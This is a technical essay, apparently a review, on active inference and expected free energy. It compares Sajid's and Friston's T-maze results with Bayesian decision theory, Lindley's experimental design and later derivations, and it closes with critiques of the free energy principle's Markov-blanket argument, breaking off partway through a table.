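Sajid and colleagues sum up their result by equating active inference with Bayesian decision theory plus optimal Bayesian design. This is right as a description of the formula. Only Lindley's measure affects the choice when all observations are equally welcome, and only the expected log preference does when the information term is removed. But they go further and conclude that agents that maximise expected utility do worse because they fail to seek out informative cues.

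This conclusion depends on what the agents can plan. Sajid and colleagues gave them ten policies, each a fixed sequence such as "go to the cue, then to the left arm", so no policy let the choice of arm depend on what the cue indicated. A mouse that commits to the left arm in advance has an expected log preference of zero, whether or not it sees the cue on the way.

Decision theory does not require a fixed sequence of actions, because Raiffa and Schlaifer's method allows a different decision after each outcome. A mouse that plans this way expects a utility of 5.76 if it visits the cue first and 0 if it guesses. The difference is the cue's value of sample information, so a utility maximiser that plans properly visits the cue without any reward for information. The simulation therefore shows a weakness of planning with fixed sequences, which affects all three agents and which the epistemic term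 happens to compensate for in this maze.

A small change to the maze prevents this. Suppose the floor near the cue is slightly cold, so being there has a log preference of −0.2. The active inference mouse gives the cue a net score of 0.49 and an arm a score of 0.60, so it goes straight to an arm and finds the cheese only half the time. The mouse that plans ahead still goes to the cue, because it would accept a loss of up to 5.76 to see the cue.

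Irrelevant information causes the opposite problem. Suppose the maze also has a screen that shows the results of two coin tosses, and the mouse's model includes the coins. The screen is worth 1.39 nats, twice as much as the cue, so the active inference mouse visits it first. The cue is then the most informative place left, so the mouse goes there on its second move. It then knows where the cheese is but has no moves left to reach it.

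### Planning over future beliefs

Friston and several of the same colleagues had already proposed a remedy in *Sophisticated Inference* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2020). The paper calls the use of fixed sequences a limitation, partly because a program can evaluate only a small number of them. Its "sophisticated" agent works out what it would believe after each possible observation and what it would then do. The name comes from economics, where sophistication means having beliefs about beliefs.

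The agent scores a first move in four steps:

1. It calculates the expected free energy of the move itself.
2. For each observation that could follow, it works out its new beliefs.
3. With those beliefs, it scores every possible next move in the same way, and continues as far ahead as it needs to.
4. It averages the scores of the later moves, giving more weight to likely observations and to moves it would probably choose, and adds the result to the score of the first move.

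The next table applies this to the maze, assuming that the mouse always makes the best second move. The scores are total benefits, so higher is better:

| First move | Information and preferences, first move only | Planning ahead, preferences only | Planning ahead, information and preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the centre | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Go to the cue | 0.69 | 5.76 | 6.45 |
| Go to the left or right arm | 0.60 | 0 | 0.66 |

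The sophisticated mouse has a much stronger reason to visit the cue, and neither the cold floor nor the screen would change its choice. But nearly all of the improvement comes from planning, since the cue is still clearly the best choice in the middle column, which leaves out information altogether.

Friston and colleagues say the problem is designed to confound agents that follow Bayesian decision theory, because "the expected payoff is the same for every sequence of moves". This is true of fixed sequences, but not of plans that depend on what the agent sees. The paper recognises that Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning already makes such plans, by having an agent maximise reward while taking into account how its own beliefs will change. Sophisticated inference reduces to this method in the limit where the agent always picks the best move. According to Friston and colleagues, the main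 remaining difference is the objective, since expected free energy also makes an agent seek information beyond what its task requires.

A sophisticated mouse with a free move would therefore still read the coin tosses. This is pointless in the maze, but it could help an animal that will later face problems its model doesn't include. Frankel and Kamenica's analysis of entropy supports this kind of curiosity for someone who faces many different decisions. The information term can also stand in for benefits beyond the agent's planning horizon.

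Looking further ahead takes much more computation. With four possible moves and two possible observations after each, there are 8 branches after one step and about a billion after ten. If the agent fixed its moves in advance, it would have about a million ten-move sequences to compare. Friston and colleagues reduce the computation by ignoring branches that the agent estimates it is unlikely to follow.

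### Expected free energy in experimental design

*Active Data Selection and Information Seeking* (Parr, Friston and Zeidman, 2024) applies expected free energy to the problem Lindley started with. The agent is a researcher who decides which data to collect and when to stop. The paper uses only simulated data.

In one of their problems, a program had to learn the shape of a curve from noisy measurements. Random choices often wasted measurements on places close to earlier ones, whereas choosing by expected information gain spread them out. Parr and colleagues then added an option to stop, with a log preference of 0.25. The program made the same first 15 choices as before, then stopped instead of continuing to 28, because the expected information gain from another measurement was too small.

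When the noise is equal everywhere, measuring wherever the reading is least predictable works as well as using the full information measure. In another simulation, Parr and colleagues made the readings noisier towards the ends of the curve. A rule based on unpredictability alone would give no reason to stop measuring there, since noise remains however much the researcher learns. The measurements chosen using the full information measure began at the centre, where readings were clearest, moved outwards, and ended when the remaining uncertainty was mostly noise.

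Parr and colleagues also simulated a clinical trial of a harmful treatment. Patients joined in groups of eight. For each group, the program chose when to check who was still alive and whether to assign a third, a half or two-thirds of the patients to the treatment. Maximising information led to later checks, because a patient who is alive at a late check must have been alive at every earlier time too. The resulting estimates were slightly better than those from random choices. When a preference for long-term survival was added, the program gradually moved patients to the placebo as evidence of harm built up. Parr and colleagues note that deciding how strongly to prefer one medical outcome over another is an ethical question. They did not systematically test how much the method improves on others.

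Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026), in *Active Inference with People*, used the method in live online experiments with 200 participants. The first experiment measured how much each person knew about a subject by asking up to 15 trivia questions. The difficulty of the questions was also unknown at the start, so the program estimated it from the answers as well. It asked the question with the largest expected information gain each time, and stopped when that gain was 0.04 nats or less.

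Participants answered 9.9 questions on average. The first few people were asked nearly all 15, because the program also used their answers to estimate how difficult the questions were. To check the accuracy, Gautheron and colleagues replayed the procedure on data from people who had answered every question. It asked 9.6 questions on average and gained 0.76 nats of information about each person's knowledge, or 96% of the 0.79 nats from all 15. Asking the same number of randomly chosen questions gained less. This is good evidence for choosing questions by expected information, but the experiment included no preferences over outcomes. As Gautheron and colleagues acknowledge, active inference without such preferences is identical to ordinary Bayesian design, so the result supports Lindley's rule rather than anything Friston added to it.

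The second experiment did include preferences. It aimed to find which of 15 questions about American history best separated people with a college education from those without one, by asking each participant only five. The program gave a log preference of +0.1 to a correct answer from a college-educated participant or a wrong answer from anyone else, and −0.1 to the other two combinations. It chose questions based on the sum of the expected log preference and the expected information gain.

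At first, the program chose questions mainly for their information gain. It began with no information about how often either group would answer each question correctly, so the first answer to a question was worth 0.19 nats, more than the largest possible preference of 0.1. As answers accumulated, the information gains shrank and the preferences began to determine its choices, so the program concentrated on the questions that best separated the groups, such as which president was the first to live in the White House.

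Gautheron and colleagues then simulated each method 300 times, using answers from 200 other people who had answered all the questions. Active inference identified the best question up to three times as often as a fixed design that asked every question equally often. Its results were closer to those of other adaptive methods, and it matched and sometimes beat Thompson sampling, a standard method that asks each question with a probability equal to its current chance of being the best. But the standard methods weren't designed for this measure of success, and the main comparison used only one set of questions and answers. In simpler problems, Gautheron and colleagues expect Thompson sampling to do better on the measure it was designed for.

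The results also depended on the size of the preference. Gautheron and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and warn that a poor choice can undermine the experiment. With a very small preference, the program only gathers information, without pursuing the goal. With a very large one, it may settle early on a question that merely looked good in the first few answers. They took 0.1 from earlier work because the theory doesn't specify a value.

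Their program plans only one question ahead, which they accept is generally worse than planning the whole sequence. They use the information term as a practical substitute because a full plan would take too long to compute while a participant waits for the next question.

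## Where the information term comes from, 2015 to 2026

Friston and many of his colleagues regard the reward for information in expected free energy as a consequence of the free energy principle, although variational free energy penalises information gain. If they are right, anything that minimises free energy has to seek information. Critics think the information term is a separate assumption that may be useful but does not follow from minimising free energy.

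### The argument from contradiction

Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, set out the usual argument for expected free energy. Suppose a creature minimises free energy and its actions carry out its prior beliefs about what it will do. If it didn't believe that it would choose policies that minimise free energy, it would pursue other policies and so wouldn't minimise free energy, which contradicts the assumption. The creature must therefore believe that it will choose the policies with the lowest expected free energy.

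The last step is the weak point, because variational free energy is calculated from an actual observation, and a future observation doesn't exist yet. Extending the formula to the future requires a choice, and the argument from contradiction works equally well for any extension.

### Two formulas for the future

Millidge and colleagues wanted an extension that keeps two properties of variational free energy. It should measure how far the agent's posterior lies from its model, and it should be an upper bound on surprisal. They took the terms of variational free energy, made them depend on the policy, and averaged over the observations the agent predicts. They called the result the free energy of the future. It differs from expected free energy in only one place:

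Free energy of the future = Σ q(s, o | π) [ln q(s | o, π) − ln p(s, o)]

Expected free energy = Σ q(s, o | π) [ln q(s | π) − ln p(s, o)]

The free energy of the future uses the beliefs the agent would hold after the observation, and expected free energy uses the beliefs it holds before. The average difference between their logarithms is the expected information gain, I, so expected free energy is the free energy of the future minus I. Splitting each formula into two terms shows the change of sign:

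Free energy of the future = −Σ q(s, o | π) ln p(o | s) + I

Expected free energy = −Σ q(o | π) ln C(o) − I

Millidge and colleagues conclude that an agent minimising the free energy of the future would pursue its goals while exploring as little as possible. In their view, the information term in expected free energy is "present by construction".

How strongly the free energy of the future discourages exploration depends on where the preferences enter the formula. If p(s, o) is the agent's forecast, the formula gives the average surprisal, which is lowest for the stuck test. If p(s, o) is instead p(s | o) C(o), as in expected free energy, the posteriors cancel and only the expected log preference remains, so the agent is indifferent to information. The table shows both versions for the four tests of the hypothesis with prior 0.9. Lower scores are better, and in the last three columns the agent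 has no preference between results.

| Test | Free energy of the future, forecast only | Free energy of the future, with preferences | Expected free energy | Free energy of the expected future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.325 | 0.693 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| Right 80% of the time | 0.573 | 0.693 | 0.620 | 0.120 |
| Broken: positive 80% of the time, whatever the truth | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.193 |
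| Stuck: always positive | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Only expected free energy ranks the tests as Lindley's scientist would, but minimizing it doesn't guarantee low surprisal. The free energy of the future is an upper bound on expected surprisal, so lowering it limits how high expected surprisal can be. Expected free energy is a lower bound when inference is accurate, which means an agent can lower it while surprisal rises. For example, if the agent's preference distribution gives a positive result a probability of 0.9, expected surprisal is 0.105 nats for the stuck test and 0.325 for the perfect test. Expected free energy is 0.105 for the stuck test and 0 for the perfect one, so the agent chooses the perfect test even though its expected surprisal is about three times as high.

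A defender could correctly answer that what the agent learns today will often reduce its surprisal later. But a calculation that covered enough future steps would include that benefit without a separate information term. Millidge and colleagues similarly suspect that deriving the best way to explore will require a model of several connected time steps and of how the agent learns.

### A proposed replacement

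The last column of the table is their own alternative, the free energy of the expected future. It is the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it wants, D(q(s, o | π) ‖ p(s, o)). Unlike expected free energy, this formula becomes variational free energy once the agent has made an observation, so the agent can use it for both perception and planning.

Millidge and colleagues split their formula into a preference term minus I, and expected it to produce the same information seeking as expected free energy. They noted that the preference term also favours noisy observations, and regarded this as a second incentive to explore. Together, though, the two incentives favour unpredictable results, whatever makes them unpredictable. If the agent's inference is exact, the whole formula reduces to D(q(o | π) ‖ C(o)), which is the risk term of expected free energy without the ambiguity term.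 Among the tests in the table, the formula therefore ranks the 80% test first, and it ranks the broken test above the perfect one because the broken test's results are closer to an even mixture.

### Future observations as hidden states

Parr and Friston had already tried another route in 2019. An agent doesn't know its future observations, so they proposed treating these observations like any other hidden state. The agent then minimises one quantity, the generalised free energy, over past and future together. For the past, it equals variational free energy. For a future time step, it is

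Σ q(s, o | π) [ln q(s | π) + ln q(o | π) − ln p(s, o)]

where p(s, o) combines the model's predictions with the agent's preferences. If the agent's beliefs about future states match its model's predictions, this equals expected free energy, apart from a constant. The agent no longer needs a special prior belief that it will minimise expected free energy, so the theory has one assumption fewer.

The information term still depends on a choice. An ordinary variational free energy for two unknowns would contain ln q(s, o | π), the logarithm of their joint probability. Parr and Friston instead use the sum of the two separate logarithms, as if states and observations were independent, but average over the joint distribution, in which they are not. The two versions differ by exactly the mutual information. Parr and Friston acknowledge that the epistemic part comes from this mismatch. They add that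 if the average also treated states and observations as independent, the method would become a standard one for missing data.

They also describe their quantity as an upper bound on expected surprisal. But the mutual information is subtracted, so the bound holds only if the complexity term is at least as large as the mutual information. The complexity term measures how far the agent's beliefs about future states depart from the model's predictions.

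In a simulated T-maze, an agent using generalised free energy and one using expected free energy both visited the cue and then collected the reward. At the start, however, the agent using expected free energy believed that it would stay at the cue, while the other already believed that it would end up in one of the arms that might contain the reward. In the generalised version, preferences make beliefs about the future more optimistic, and these beliefs influence the present choice. Parr and Friston compare this to someone shopping for ingredients because they believe they will eat dinner. The maze can't show which version is right, since the two agents make the same moves.

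### Information as a processing cost

An example shows how an information term can represent a processing cost, as Ortega and Braun suggested in 2015. Suppose that a person has habits, described by the probabilities p₀(a) of taking each action a, and that departing from them takes effort. A person with limited capacity might choose new probabilities p(a) to maximise

Σ p(a) U(a) − (1/β) D(p ‖ p₀)

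where U is the utility and β is large if thinking is cheap. If the person faces many situations and the habits are their average behaviour, the average divergence is the mutual information between the situation and the action. A driver who responds differently to every road sign processes more information than one who drives the same way regardless.

The processing cost has the same mathematical form as Lindley's measure but the opposite sign. The two are compatible because they apply to different steps. Lindley's measure concerns what an observation reveals about the world, while the processing cost concerns how closely an action depends on the situation. An information term in a free energy is therefore not enough to determine whether an agent should seek information or use less of it.

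Gottwald and Braun trace some of the confusion to two different ideas that share a name. One is a trade-off between an average energy, or cost, and entropy. It comes from the principle of maximum entropy, a rule for choosing the least committed beliefs that fit what is known. If someone knows only that a die shows 2 on average, the principle gives a probability of about 0.48 to a one and 0.02 to a six. The formula contains a constant, set by the known average, that converts entropy into units of energy. In thermodynamics, temperature plays this role.

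The other idea is variational free energy, which measures how far an agent's beliefs are from a reference model. It compares log probabilities with each other, so it needs no conversion constant. Active inference belongs to this second tradition, although expected free energy looks like a trade-off between two goals. A trade-off would normally need a constant that sets how much of one goal to give up for the other.

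### Models in which curiosity disappears

Even if one accepts expected free energy, the information term has no effect in linear-Gaussian models, a large class that engineers use for tasks such as tracking and steering vehicles. Corva (2026) explains the problem with a one-dimensional example in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*.

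An agent is somewhere on a line. Its belief about its position has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It moves by a distance u of its choice, and a random disturbance adds 1 to the variance, so its predicted position has mean u and variance 2. It then reads a sensor whose error has variance 1. The variance of its posterior is

(2 × 1) / (2 + 1) = 0.67

and the expected information gain is ½ ln(1 + 2/1), or 0.55 nats. Neither number depends on u. An action changes where the agent expects to be but not how precisely it will know its position, so every action has the same epistemic value and the term drops out of the comparison.

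Magnus Koudahl, Wouter Kouw and Bert de Vries proved in 2021 that this holds for every policy and every planning horizon in such models. By Corva's account, they also considered actions that change the dynamics themselves, such as by scaling the distance from the origin instead of adding to it. These actions change the variance, so an agent that cared only about information would have reason to prefer some of them. In the full formula, however, part of the information term cancels part of the preference term, leaving risk plus a constant. Koudahl and colleagues concluded that these agents "do not exhibit epistemic drives under any circumstances".

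That conclusion depends partly on what counts as an epistemic drive. When the noise is constant, more varied observations are also more informative. An agent with very broad preferences has the lowest risk when its observations vary widely, so it would still choose the more informative dynamics even though no separate information term remains.

It is reasonable for curiosity to disappear when actions only shift the agent's position. No action would help the agent measure its position better, so Lindley's rule would also give every action the same score. But in some linear models with normal errors, the choice of action does affect the expected gain. When a researcher fits a straight line to two measurements, the choice of settings can change the expected gain from 0.55 to 1.10 nats, because it changes how the readings depend on the unknown slope.

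Control engineers have studied the same distinction since the work of A. A. Feldbaum, who observed that a controller may need to probe a system as well as steer it. Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse later used the term "dual effect" for cases where an action changes how accurately the controller will know the state. The standard linear problem has no dual effect, and the best controller can act as if its estimate were the true state. Corva regards the 2021 result as a rediscovery of this fact some fifty years later.

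Corva restores the information term by making the sensor less accurate away from the origin, with an error variance of 1 + s² at position s. An agent that stays at 0 has an error variance of 1 and gains 0.55 nats. One that moves to 2 has an error variance of 5 and gains only ½ ln(1 + 2/5), or 0.17 nats. The agent now has a reason to stay where its sensor works well. These figures use a common approximation that evaluates the noise at the predicted position. Because the true position is uncertain, the average error variance is actually 3 for the agent that stays and 7 for the one that moves.

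Corva also proves a general version. If actions can move the state and the noise depends on the state, then under mild conditions epistemic value varies between actions, and no linear filter with fixed settings can reproduce the agent's beliefs. The theorem identifies when an information term can influence behaviour, but it assumes expected free energy rather than deriving it.

### Adding information through the prior

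Researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology have tried to obtain expected free energy from ordinary variational inference. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues, 2025) did this by changing the model. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026) refined the result in a paper with the same title.

They start with a model that predicts the future and multiply it by a preference distribution over states. They then multiply it by three further factors, which they call epistemic priors:

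- a weight on each policy that grows with the entropy of the states it could lead to
- a weight on each state that falls with the noise of the observations there
- a weight on each combination of state and observation equal to e^D, where D is the divergence between the agent's beliefs about the model's parameters after and before the observation.

Minimising variational free energy with this enlarged model is the same as minimising the average expected free energy of the policies plus a complexity term.

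The 80% test shows how the last factor works, if the truth of the hypothesis counts as a parameter. A negative result changes the agent's beliefs by 0.164 nats, so the factor multiplies that result's weight by 1.18. A positive result changes them by only 0.040 nats, so the factor multiplies its weight by 1.04. Variational free energy contains the logarithms of these factors, and their average, 0.073 nats, is Lindley's expected gain.

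The planning method is derived from epistemic priors that are themselves assumed. With these priors, general-purpose inference software can do the planning. The method also produced plans that respond to events, which did better than fixed sequences when moves had random results. But the priors contain the information terms they are meant to explain. They also depend on the posterior that the agent is still computing, whereas a prior in Lindley's sense is settled before the data arrive.

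The 2025 paper says that expected free energy without the risk term reduces to Lindley's experimental design. This is right if the agent's preferences are over observations, because removing the preference term then leaves only the information gain. It is not generally right for the version in the theorem, where the preferences are over states. When the only unknown is a hidden state, removing risk from that version leaves the noise. Neither the perfect test nor the stuck test has any noise, so they would score the same.

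### Demanding a minimum of information

Kouw (2026), in *Expected free energy as an information constraint on the Bethe Lagrangian*, leaves the model's priors unchanged and adds an information constraint. Kouw first shows that if an agent's predictions follow its model exactly, its free energy for the future has no information term. It contains only two terms, which measure how far the agent's choice of policies departs from its habits and how well the expected observations match its preferences.

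Kouw then requires the expected information gain to be at least as large as the entropy of the preference distribution. The standard mathematics of constrained optimisation gives each policy π a probability proportional to

p(π) exp(expected log preference + γI)

where p(π) is the policy's prior probability and γ is the weight on information. The agent doesn't choose γ directly. If its preferred policies already supply enough information, γ is zero. Otherwise γ rises until the agent meets the requirement. If no policy can supply enough, γ grows without limit, and Kouw's program stops it at 1,000. When γ happens to equal 1, the result is exactly expected free energy.

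Kouw assumes the requirement here and derives the weight from it. The size of the requirement is hard to justify on general grounds. An agent that is indifferent among many observations has a high-entropy preference distribution, so it must collect a lot of information, even if none of it is relevant to its goals.

### A derivation without expected free energy

Kenny tries to build active inference for discrete states without assuming expected free energy. The main assumption is that an agent should keep its beliefs about past and future as close as possible to its model, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For past observations, this gives variational free energy. For the future, it gives the divergence of the agent's predicted states from the states its model leads it to expect.

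Kenny shows that this divergence is at least as large as a preference term minus the expected information gain. Minimising it should therefore increase information gain, but Kenny notes that this is not guaranteed, because the agent might reduce the preference term instead. The four tests differ only in how well they measure the same hidden state, and the criterion for the future depends only on the states, so all four get the same score and the agent has no incentive to choose a more informative test.

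Kenny also identifies two approximations behind the standard formula for expected free energy. One replaces the agent's beliefs after a future observation with its beliefs before it, which, taken literally, means the agent will learn nothing from the observation. The other replaces the model's own posterior with the agent's approximate one. Without either approximation, the average free energy of future observations equals the divergence over states plus the entropy of the observations. An agent minimising this average would avoid unpredictable observations, including informative ones. Kenny's calculation is therefore consistent with the conclusion of Millidge and colleagues that simply averaging free energy over the future doesn't produce curiosity.

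### The price of a nat

Expected free energy gives a nat of information the same weight as a unit of log preference. Lindley didn't need to weigh information against preferences, because his measure compares experiments only with each other. Bernardo's logarithmic reward for a scientific report, A log q + B, also doesn't fix the weight of information, since A can be any positive number.

The practical effect of the equal weight depends on the scale of the preferences. If one unit of log preference is worth $100, the 80% test, with an expected gain of 0.073 nats, is worth about $7 for its information alone. If one unit is worth $1,000, the same information is worth $73. For the person who can earn $100 or lose $400 by acting on the hypothesis, the test is worth $14 on either scale.

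One of Kouw's simulations shows how much can depend on this scale. An agent had to reach one of two goals on a grid. Only one gave a reward, and a cue at the end of a dead-end corridor showed which. The preference distribution gave a reward a probability of 0.998, and gave 0.001 each to a loss and to nothing happening, so a loss was no worse than waiting. Each step without a reward scored 6.9 units worse than a step with one, while learning which goal was right could yield at most 0.69 nats of information. The agent that minimised expected free energy never visited the cue, and reached the right goal in 45% of 200 trials. When Kouw changed the preferences so that a loss was worse than waiting, the same kind of agent visited the cue every time and succeeded in all but one trial.

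A higher weight on information helped Kouw's constrained agent on the grid, where it visited the cue every time with the original preferences and reached the right goal in 84% of trials. But it was required to gain more information than any plan could supply, so its weight was the program's upper limit of 1,000. A higher weight hurt in another task, where agents could either study a gate whose effects they didn't know or visit a cue that showed where the reward was. The constrained agent studied the gate for the first 29 trials and chose the right goal in 90.5% of all trials. An agent with the standard weight of 1 last studied the gate on trial 15 and was right in 95.5% of trials.

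It is also hard to test whether animals or people give information and log preferences equal weight, as the standard theory does. In versions of active inference with a confidence factor, doubling this factor and halving all the log preferences has the same effect on behaviour as doubling the weight on information. A researcher who estimates both the confidence factor and the size of the preferences from the same choices can therefore fit any weight on information. Testing for equal weight requires measuring either the confidence factor or the size of the preferences independently.

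Kelly's gambling problem itself determines the value of information. At a track that takes no cut, a nat of information adds a nat of growth. This benefit comes entirely from better bets, so the gambler's expected growth already includes it, and a separate information term would count it twice. If the wire carries the result of the 80% test, a gambler who made this mistake would be willing to pay up to 0.146 nats of growth per bet for a signal that adds 0.073. At that price, the gambler's wealth would typically shrink by about 7% with every bet.

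## Whether the principle follows from physics, the debate since 2013

The free energy principle began as the argument that organisms must keep their free energy low to survive. In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) reversed the argument, claiming that any system that lasts and has a boundary of a certain statistical kind will appear to minimise free energy, and so to infer what lies outside it. He thought this made lifelike behaviour almost inevitable wherever forces act over short distances. In 2019 he developed this in a long monograph, *A free energy principle for a particular physics*. If the argument works, inference follows from the physics of anything that persists, so nobody has to assume that organisms make inferences.

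### Boundaries and steady states

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates two other sets statistically. Someone who knows the values in the blanket learns nothing more about either set from the other. The result of the 80% test, for example, is a blanket between the hypothesis and the scientist's belief about it. Someone who hears only that the scientist now gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.973 learns that it is probably true, but someone who has already seen the positive result learns nothing more about the hypothesis from hearing this.

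Friston divides a Markov blanket into sensory states, which internal states do not directly influence, and active states, which external states do not directly influence. In his main example, the surface of a cell, the membrane is sensory, and the protein filaments beneath it, which can move the cell, are active. External states correspond to the hidden state s of the earlier theory, and sensory states to the observation o. According to Friston, a candle flame cannot have a Markov blanket, because the gas streaming off its surface destroys any pattern of interactions almost at once.

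A system is in a steady state if the probability of finding it in each condition stays the same, even as its condition changes. A resting heart is always moving, but it spends about the same share of each minute in each phase of its beat. Animals grow, age and die, so they can be in a steady state only for limited periods. In 2013 Friston had in mind processes that last from seconds to hours.

### From a boundary to inference

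The argument treats the motion of a system as a drift plus random noise. In its later form, it has four steps:

1. The system has a steady state, which gives each condition x a probability p(x). The drift then has two parts. One leads downhill on the surprisal −ln p(x), towards more probable conditions, and the other circulates among conditions that are equally probable. A marble in a shaken bowl shows the first part. The shaking scatters it, and the slope brings it back towards the middle, where it spends most of its time.
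2. Internal and external states do not influence each other directly, the blanket separates them statistically, and no circulation links the inside to the outside. The internal and active states then drift downhill on the surprisal of the system's own states.
3. For each state of the blanket there is a most likely internal state and a probability distribution over external states. If no two blanket states share a most likely internal state, each of these internal states corresponds to one distribution, which Friston interprets as a belief.
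4. This belief is by definition the exact posterior, so the free energy equals the surprisal. The most likely internal and active states therefore appear to minimise free energy, as perception and action do in active inference.

The third step requires very little. Each surface temperature of a stone in a field corresponds to a most likely core temperature and a range of probable air temperatures, so the core temperature could count as a belief about the air. Friston and colleagues accept that the argument also works with the labels exchanged, so that the environment infers the state of the organism.

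### Gaps in the proof

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) divided the 2013 version into six steps and showed that three fail.

One problem was that Friston and his colleagues had defined a Markov blanket in two ways, one based on which states influence which and the other on which states are statistically independent. Neither definition implies the other. In one of the counterexamples, a linear system of four variables, the internal and external variables do not directly influence each other but still have a correlation of 0.15 when the blanket is held fixed.

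In a simpler example, a wall switches at random between 0 and 1 every second, and a cell on each side copies the value the wall had one second earlier. The two cells always agree, but the wall's present value carries no information about either cell's value. The wall's present state is therefore not a Markov blanket, even though all influence passes through the wall.

Biehl and colleagues also found systems for which no belief encoded by the internal states makes the drift decrease free energy. Where such a belief exists, it can be far from the posterior. The divergence between the two has a slope of zero everywhere, which shows only that it is constant, possibly at a large value. Friston had argued that the zero slope put the divergence at its minimum, so the belief must equal the posterior.

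Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2021) replied in *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* that of the critics' observations "some are correct and none confound the FEP". They conceded that the principle applies only to blankets that arise from sparse coupling, in which no state depends on all the others, and that early papers had not made this explicit. They also explained that beliefs belong to the average internal state for each blanket state, which the 2013 paper had not specified. They answered the objection about unlimited divergence by noting that free energy is an upper bound on surprisal however large the divergence is. That is true, but a belief that can be arbitrarily far from the posterior is hardly the result of successful inference.

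Moving to average internal states avoids the counterexamples but creates another difficulty. As Biehl and colleagues point out, the average internal state for a given blanket state depends only on the blanket. Anyone who knows the blanket already knows the "belief", and the actual internal state adds no further information about what is outside. It is therefore unclear why the inside of the system, rather than its surface, should count as holding the belief.

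The critique does not affect models whose designers assume that an agent minimises free energy or expected free energy. The simulation of the mouse that visits a cue before looking for cheese, for example, does not depend on the physical argument.

### What happens in linear systems

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, worked through the argument for linear systems whose parts influence one another only weakly, which are among the simplest systems it could apply to. They asked how many of these systems meet the argument's conditions, and what the principle can be used to learn about those that do.

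If the influences are very weak, a Markov blanket exists approximately. A more accurate calculation shows that internal and external states generally become dependent when the same blanket state influences both, unless several such effects cancel. The condition that there be no circulation between the parts is stricter still. It requires their influences to be symmetric, so that the environment affects the senses exactly as the senses affect the environment. The sun, however, affects the eye without being affected by it. The 2021 reply relaxed this condition to allow circulation between the environment and the senses. Aguilera and colleagues answered that it was unclear how this case leads to the minimisation of free energy, and that similar problems remain.

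Their other objection applies even to systems that meet every condition. The argument describes how external states move on average for a given blanket state, and treats this as the movement of the most likely external state. The two can have opposite signs. Suppose an external variable y and a blanket variable b follow these equations, with equally strong noise in each:

dy/dt = −y + 2b + noise

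db/dt = −y − b + noise

Without noise, both variables spiral in to zero. In the steady state, the most likely value of y for a given b is 0.2b. When b is 1, y rises at an average rate of −0.2 + 2 = 1.8. But b falls at an average rate of 1.2, so the most likely value of y falls at 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24. Someone who confused these two rates for y would conclude that its most likely value moves away from zero, when the system returns there.

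Defenders of the principle had already weakened their claim to say that systems perform inference only on average. Aguilera and colleagues thought this did not help, because the average can point in the wrong direction. They compared the weaker claim to saying that organisms on average maximise the number of genes they pass on, which is little help in predicting what a particular animal will do, because that depends on its history.

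In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) agreed that earlier papers were ambiguous about how the most likely state moves. But they argued that the critics had misinterpreted surprisal and free energy, especially their slopes and minima. They also said that discussing the critique had greatly improved understanding of the theory's mathematics and scope.

### A statistical tool or a real boundary?

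*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2021), by Jelle Bruineberg and three colleagues, raised the philosophical objection that Friston's followers had begun to treat Markov blankets, a statistical tool, as physical boundaries between organisms and the world. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had introduced the blankets for working with statistical models, where a person predicting a variable can ignore everything else in the model if they know the values of the variables in its blanket. A blanket in a model of an organism does not establish that the organism has such a boundary.

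The literature on the principle contains examples that support this worry. Friston and colleagues note that in a system without memory, the present is a blanket between the past and the future, although the present is not a physical boundary like a membrane. *Answering Schrödinger's question* compares a blanket to a cell surface, the lining of the sense organs, or "carefully chosen nodes of the World Wide Web" around a province. In the last case, the boundary depends on who chooses the nodes. In the 2013 account, a candle flame could not have a blanket, but when Friston and colleagues discussed in 2022 what distinguishes different kinds of systems with blankets, they compared candle flames, as high-entropy systems, with concierges, as low-entropy ones.

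The 2022 paper treats the separation as a definition, under which something exists as a distinct thing if and only if it has a boundary of this kind. A definition cannot be false, but biologists would still have to show that cells and animals meet it, and that it does not fit many things they would never call organisms.

### From states to paths

Since 2022, defenders have increasingly defined the boundary by histories, or paths, instead of momentary states. The internal and external paths must be independent, given the blanket's path and the starting point. The wall with two copying cells passes this test because the wall's full history determines what both cells have held, so neither cell gives any further information about the other. More generally, if internal and external states influence each other only through the blanket, and each part has its own separate sources of noise, their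 paths are independent in this way even without a steady state.

Da Costa (2023), a mathematician who trained with Friston, calls this the proper way to define the boundary in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*. He writes that when he first studied the principle it was "a physicist's intuition" without rigorous foundations. He also describes a conjecture, with only partial proofs so far, that a blanket over paths implies a blanket over states in random systems with enough variables and sufficiently nonlinear behaviour. Aguilera and colleagues expected the opposite, that stronger and nonlinear influences would make blankets rarer. Mathematicians could settle this disagreement without animal experiments.

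Friston and colleagues also use paths to derive expected free energy, but for this they must also assume that noise in the system's sensory, active and internal states is negligible. The environment can remain noisy. For a given course of external events, the system's sensations and behaviour then determine each other. Individual neurons are noisy, but Friston and colleagues reply that averaging over thousands of them almost eliminates the noise.

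Let a be a path of internal and active states, or a course of behaviour for short, and p(a) its probability from the present starting point. Under this assumption,

−ln p(a) = expected surprisal of a and its sensations − expected information gain

The right-hand side is the expected free energy of a, so the most probable behaviour is the one with the lowest expected free energy. The last term is again Lindley's measure, in this case the information that the sensations under a are expected to give about external events.

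### Why some creatures explore

The formula in this derivation applies equally to a system that rarely explores, so the derivation does not show that systems with little internal noise must be curious, although it seems to. Suppose two animals can each stay in a dark burrow or go out and see which of two equally likely places contains food. The timid one goes out 25% of the time and the bold one 75%.

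| Animal and behaviour | Probability | Expected surprisal (nats) | Expected information gain (nats) | Expected free energy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timid, stays | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Timid, explores | 0.25 | 2.08 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
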